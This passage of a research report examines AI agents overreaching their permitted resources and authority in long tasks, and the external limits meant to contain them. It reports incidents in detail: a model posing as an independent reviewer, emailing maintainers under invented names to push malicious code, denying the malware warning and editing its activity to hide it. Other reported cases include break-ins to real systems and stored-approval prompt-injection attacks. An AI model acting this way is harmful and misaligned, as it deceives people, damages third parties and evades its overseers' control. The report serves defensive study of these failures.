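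Anthropic did find a training method that would probably have helped. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible. On those tasks, the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Staff found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that version, which it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

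### The UK institute's own incident

AISI had its own incident in late July, while running 122 attempts at a hacking challenge with seven models. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs, but that is too few runs to show that they wouldn't.

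In the worst case, a single run of more than 34 hours, Mythos 5 found a public software project on GitHub and apparently believed, wrongly, that it was connected to the task. It proposed a change containing malicious code. To get the change accepted, it created a second account that posed as an independent reviewer, and it emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. According to the technical report, excerpted in Willison (2026), the model planned to wait a few minutes before posting the fake review so that it wouldn't look coordinated. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the model denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

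One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left, so resources carried over from one episode to the next, as they had with OpenAI's package store.

The evidence is mixed, and AISI isn't certain what Mythos 5 understood. The model hid evidence, which suggests it knew the maintainers would object, but it could have believed they were characters in an exercise. AISI had not finished its analysis when it published the report in August.

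Some of the behaviour is explained by mistakes in the prompt, which in a number of runs led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI says that it hadn't expected behaviour this severe, and that it hadn't previously seen a need to tell models trained to behave well that they shouldn't manipulate people.

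Other developers have had similar incidents. According to DHInsights, Meta reported in early August that a model it was testing had broken into another company. Google has also confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests.

### What the rates can and cannot show

Anthropic's two searches produced very different rates of break-ins because they covered different sets of transcripts. The first covered about 141,000 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and found six in which it broke into real systems, or one in 23,500. The second covered 481 million transcripts of many kinds and raised the total to seven, or one in 69 million. Most of the extra transcripts came from settings where an agent had little opportunity to do anything similar, so the lower rate doesn't mean the agents are safer.

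It helps to separate two probabilities:

overall rate = chance of meeting a tempting situation × chance of overreaching in that situation

Suppose one session in 10,000 involves a task that an agent can't finish within its authority, and the agent overreaches in 30% of those sessions. The overall rate is then 3 in 100,000, so a company that runs ten million sessions should expect about 300 cases. The re-enactments and the study of faults estimate only how often agents overreach when they face such a task. Nobody has a good estimate of how often such tasks arise, and Anthropic says that it doesn't know how often the conditions in its re-enactments occur in ordinary use.

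The security tests ran without the safeguards found in commercial products, so they are a poor guide to how those products behave. Anthropic calculates that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The tests are more relevant to AI developers and to institutes like AISI, which often run models without those filters.

Researchers also chose many of the cases because something had gone wrong. METR picked incidents for its catalogue partly because they looked interesting, and Anthropic's replays start from runs that had already ended badly. Researchers can use replays to explain why an agent acted as it did in a run, but not to measure how often agents get into that situation. In most of these studies, language models also did much of the grading.

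### Does length itself make a difference?

None of these studies varies only the length of an episode or only the openness of the action space. The pilot by Jha and colleagues comes closest for length. They gave Opus 4.8 the same tasks with and without a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal, in 40 runs each. With the mode on, the number of medium- and high-severity behaviours rose from 39 to 52, and the number the agent successfully carried out rose from 26 to 35. The experiment is small, and the mode changes the agent's instructions as well as how long it works.

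In the main study, runs with meltdowns were longer than runs without them. That doesn't show that length causes meltdowns, because looking for a way around a fault also takes extra steps. Most of the agents overreached quickly. Jha and colleagues calculate that stopping every run after ten steps would have prevented only 20% of the meltdowns. An agent that meets an obstacle early can therefore overreach even in a short run.

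Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident suggest that instructions could lose their effect over a long task. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern. An instruction given at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end, though Anthropic didn't test delays that long.

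The evidence on action spaces is even weaker. Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 in four harnesses and found different kinds of meltdown in each, but the harnesses differ in their instructions as well as their tools. AISI gave its agents access to the open internet but didn't run the same challenge in a closed environment for comparison.

A better experiment would give one model the same task, with the same missing resource, and change only the time limit or the available tools. It would also have to measure the agent's hourly rate of overreaching. An agent with a constant 1% chance of overreaching each hour will do so at least once in about 21% of 24-hour episodes, because longer episodes give it more opportunities. Only a rising hourly rate would show that agents become more inclined to overreach as an episode goes on.

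## Limits enforced from outside the agent

Instructions and training affect how often an agent overreaches, but neither makes overreach impossible. Under the enforcement reading of the bounded-resource condition, a service is bounded because the systems around it block any use of resources beyond its allotment, whatever the agent tries.

### Drexler's argument from structure

Drexler's essay on the open agency model divides a large project into separate roles. Some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose. Other systems carry out the chosen steps on a set schedule and budget, and still others monitor the work so that people can revise the plan. Institutions already manage large projects this way. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* points out that spacecraft reach the Moon although no single person understands everything about them. Institutions direct such projects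 through authority, delegation, accountability and review, without controlling what their staff think or hope for.

The roles don't require weak or specialised AI, and Drexler notes that one very capable model could fill all of them. He expects the structure to make failures less catastrophic when developers have only partly succeeded in training a model to behave well.

A budget written into the agent's instructions works only if the agent obeys it, while a balance in a payment system that the agent can't edit limits spending whether or not the agent cooperates. Drexler's essays are mostly about who should set budgets and authority, and contain little about the mechanisms that would hold an agent to them. Drexler's 2019 report comes closer in its discussion of controls at a system's boundaries. These controls also limit everything inside the system, since a component can't pass on information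 it never received.

The comparison with institutions is less helpful here because institutions depend heavily on cooperation. Many employees could misuse their employer's systems but don't, because they accept the rules or fear losing their jobs. The second reason doesn't apply to an agent whose episode ends with the task.

An open action space also makes it harder to separate planning from execution. An agent moving a website to a new database makes hundreds of small plans that nobody reviews. People can separate planning from execution at the points where they approve a step, but within each step the agent does both, so the limits have to apply while the step is under way.

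### Quotas, credentials, networks and launch caps

A quota works if the agent can reach a resource only through software that tracks how much it uses. Suppose the bank's fraud-detection agent sends every computing job to a scheduler. The scheduler checks whether enough GPU-hours remain to cover the most that the job could use. If so, it subtracts that amount and starts the job. Otherwise, it rejects the job. Because the scheduler subtracts the maximum in advance, a long job can't run past the limit before the next check.

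Subagents make spending limits harder to enforce. *AIP* (2026), a proposed standard for identifying agents, lets an agent write a limit such as 50 cents into the token it gives another agent. The limit applies to each token separately, and the token doesn't record what its holder has already spent, so other software has to keep the running total. Without that total, three subagents with 50-cent tokens could spend $1.50 even if their orchestrator had only 50 cents left.

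That software also has to handle simultaneous requests. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes two subagents that both have permission to use a resource when only one unit remains. If both check the balance before either spends, both will find enough. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, therefore requires the subagents' budgets to total no more than the parent has left. The accounting must also be "atomic", meaning that the check and the deduction happen as one indivisible step.

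A short-lived credential that works for only one task limits access much as a quota limits resource use. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers listed the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model couldn't add to the list. When the agent makes a request, the service checks that the credential is genuine and hasn't expired, then checks that it covers the requested action on that particular resource. If it doesn't, the service refuses the request, and the agent can try something else.

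One version also requires the holder to sign each request with a secret key, so a copied credential doesn't work without the key. This might have stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from using the GitHub token it found, unless the owner had left the key in the same place. A short lifetime also helps, because a credential that expires after 20 minutes is useless to an agent that finds it the next day.

Developers can also run an agent without network access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs this way by default, and on a client's own machine the operating system typically confines it to the project's folder. A client who turns the network on can list the permitted addresses. OpenAI applies that list to any program the agent's commands start, so the agent can't bypass it by writing its own program.

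Launch caps limit how many subagents can run and how deeply they can nest. Claude Code's default is three layers, while OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default of five. These caps don't limit a job's total cost, so developers also need a spending cap. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that developers building on Claude can set one in dollars, but none is set by default.

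### Permissions that can only shrink

An orchestrator shouldn't be able to give a subagent more authority than it has. *DelegateGuard* (2026) turns this into a set of checks, including:

operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)

destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)

depth(child) < depth(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right, and depth is the number of further layers an agent may launch. In the paper's example, an orchestrator summarises confidential contracts and may send results to the user or to internal systems. It can launch a subagent that only formats the summary and returns it to the user. If it tries to let that subagent also send results to an outside web address, the software rejects the launch before the subagent receives anything. Under the AOS design, an agent that needs more than its parent holds must get a new grant from an independent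 authority.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that the set of resources an agent could damage never grows from one link to the next in a chain of subagents, provided that permissions and budgets can only shrink and each subagent inherits the record of what its parent has already used. Muruaga's system also blocks dangerous combinations of permitted actions, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing someone outside the company.

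Muruaga tested the system by inserting a harmful action straight after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results did not depend on the model choosing to behave well. In four simulated settings, attempts to steal data succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the system and never with it. The system was less effective against attacks that used permissions the task needed. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulative ones.

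These results support the enforcement reading, because the limits held without the agent's cooperation. But Muruaga assumes that no attacker can compromise the software that makes the decisions.

### Following one request

Suppose the bank's agent finds that it needs last year's fraud records, which belong to another team. In a system that combines these limits, its request might go as follows:

1. The agent tries to open the records. The database refuses and reports which permission is missing.
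2. The agent asks a separate program, the credential issuer, for read access to those records for 20 minutes, and gives its reason.
3. The issuer checks the bank's fixed rules. If they forbid this agent from ever seeing the records, the request ends here.
4. If the rules leave the decision to a person, the issuer contacts the team that owns the records.
5. The team agrees. The issuer creates a new credential that allows only reading, only for these records and only during this task.
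6. The agent gives a subagent a narrower copy that covers just the month it needs. The database checks the credential every time either of them uses it.
7. After 20 minutes the credential stops working, whether or not the agent has finished.

The agent's honesty matters mainly in the second step, because a false reason could mislead the team. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) recommends basing the message to the owner on the issuer's own records rather than the agent's account.

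In OpenAI's Codex, an action that needs new approval fails if nobody is available to answer, and the software reports the error to the agent that delegated the work. This protects the records but may leave the agent with a task it can't finish.

### Approvals that outlast their task

Many products store approvals so that they don't have to ask the same question twice. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight coding agents and found that four could reuse an approval in a later task. The agents differed in how broadly they applied it. Goose, for example, stores the name of the tool, while OpenCode stores the exact command. After one ordinary task, Goose would have allowed every later action in the test that normally needs approval. After 64 tasks, Gemini CLI would have allowed 84% of them and OpenCode 11%.

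Zhang and colleagues then ran 508 simulated attacks on models from six families. In each attack, text that the agent read during its work contained malicious instructions. An attack counted as successful only if the harmful action went ahead without new approval, so the success rate with no stored approvals was zero by design. The approvals from 64 earlier harmless tasks, applied to any later use of the same tool, raised it considerably for four families:

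| Model | Attack success after 64 earlier tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% |

The models did not become more willing to cause harm. Gemini attempted the harmful action in 90.3% of cases with no stored approvals and in only 47.6% after 64 tasks. The attacks succeeded more often because the software had stopped asking. For GPT-4.1 after 64 tasks, the calculation is:

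0.408 (attempts the action) × 0.995 (needs no new approval) × 0.687 (achieves the attacker's aim) = 0.279

Narrower approvals helped, but only approvals tied to the task removed the effect:

| Where an earlier approval still applied | Attack success in the four affected families |
|---|---|
| Any use of the same tool | 11.4–35.1% |
| Related resources | 1.6–11.6% |
| Exactly the same resource | 1.2–3.9% |
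| Only the same task | 0% |

For the last row, Zhang and colleagues used PAuth, a system from *Beyond OAuth* (2026). PAuth derives the operations a task requires from its description, and services check each request against them. However, clients have to approve the same action again in every new task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a task description can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could include requests for more than the client intended.

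In a further test on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose themselves, stored approvals raised attack success by an average of 24.9 percentage points across 55 cases. The attackers changed what an approved command would do, for example by replacing a program it runs.

These are attacks by outsiders, but an agent stuck on its own task could use the same leftover permissions to overreach. These permissions also let an agent's allotment grow over weeks of ordinary use without anyone deciding to enlarge it.

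### Credentials that widen and narrow

Tying every permission to a task doesn't settle how much access a long task should get. Parkinson and colleagues propose starting the agent with a small baseline and letting it gain more access, up to a maximum that its owner has set. Each increase expires automatically, after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in their example.

A fixed ceiling forbids some combinations of capabilities. For instance, an agent that has read untrusted text and seen private data can't also get a way to send information out. Giving up its access to the private data doesn't lift this restriction, because the data may still be in its context.

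Within the ceiling, the agent pays for borrowed access from a budget that slowly refills:

cost per minute = s × (sum of h × w over all borrowed permissions)

Here w is the power of a permission, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor s depends on how many elements of a forbidden three-element combination the agent already has. It is 1.5 if the agent has one and 3 if it has two, and the system always refuses the third.

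In one example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute. An agent repairing software borrows read access, finds the fault, borrows write access for 6 minutes, and returns both. This uses 93 units, whereas borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes would have used 240.

In another example, malicious text leads an agent to request access to one private code repository after another. By the eighth, the agent is using its budget at 49.3 units per minute, up from 3.5. The system holds back the ninth request and sends the owner a question about it, then adds later requests to that question until it covers 22 repositories. Ten minutes after the ninth request, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories. The ceiling separately blocks the agent's attempts to publish what it has read.

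These figures come from a short simulation, with values that Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the mechanism. Nobody has yet tested whether real models would respond to the prices. The idea resembles Drexler's proposal to count resource use against an agent, but it does this through the agent's environment instead of its training. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a model has no built-in reason to save its budget, but the ceiling and the budget would hold even if the model ignored the prices.

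They also prove a limit on the total access an agent can borrow, measured as power multiplied by minutes:

total ≤ starting budget + refill rate × minutes + any extra the owner approves

With the example's values and no extra approvals, the limit is 900 for a one-hour episode and 3,600 for a ten-hour one. The average access an agent can hold falls from 15 to 6, but the longer episode still allows more in total. Subagents draw on the same budget, so launching them doesn't increase it. The limit restricts how much access an agent has, but the agent can still do harm within it, for example by leaking a secret in seconds.

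### What tight limits cost

Tight limits also block legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used 600 office tasks at a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it needs. Before a task starts, a language model predicts from its description which permissions it will need. Limits for each department removed 27.9% of the unnecessary risk, as Noyan measures it, and adding the predictions raised this to 84.4%. The measure weights each permission by how dangerous it is, but it also counts removing a permission the task needed as a gain.

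On 100 test tasks, a small model that Noyan had trained withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a practical system should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks while keeping unnecessary permissions rare, and no version met that standard. If a long job consists of ten such tasks and the mistakes are independent, even the 11% rate gives a 69% chance that at least one task lacks a permission it needs. Muruaga's system also interfered with agents' work, reducing their success at assigned tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

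Long jobs also need resources that nobody could have predicted from the description. An agent may learn only in its third hour that an old database depends on a server it can't reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. An agent also has the strongest incentive to look for another way in when it lacks a permission it needs. Tight limits that are easy to get around could therefore lead to more attempts at overreach than looser ones.

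The usual remedy is to let the agent ask a person, but people get tired of answering. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

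Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and has since made automatic review the default for most individual users. The reviewer is more consistent than a tired person, but it judges each action, so it isn't a fixed limit like a quota.

This makes the attack study by Zhang and colleagues look less reassuring. No attacks succeeded without stored approvals, but that result depends on the assumption that asking the user again stops the attack. A user who approves nearly everything would let many attacks through.

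One of Anthropic's figures supports Drexler's structure, in which people choose between plans. Users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Users probably reject some plans over quality or taste, not safety, but they still seem to judge a plan more carefully than each of its many steps.

### Isolation as an engineering problem

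A limit works only if the agent cannot get around it. Parkinson and colleagues call this their most demanding assumption, because every way an agent can act has to go through the issuer. A token left in a configuration file violates this assumption, as did the shared package store at OpenAI, which agents used to exchange messages and reach the internet.

A defender of Drexler can reply that these were engineering faults. OpenAI could have built a store that agents could only download from, and companies can search their systems for stray tokens. Each known fault has a remedy, and none shows that limits can't work. Computer security also offers some encouragement, since banks and hospitals keep running despite constant attempts to break in.

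The reply is fair, but reading "bounded" as an enforced limit makes it describe the whole installation rather than the service. The same model doing the same task could be bounded at one company and unbounded at another that had left a password in a folder the agent could read. A client buying the service would have to inspect the installation to know which case applied.

Engineers can also fix only the faults they know about, and an agent that works for 30 hours has a long time to find others. The agent searches harder when it has more to gain, so developers who rely on enforcement still have a reason to reduce its incentive to search.
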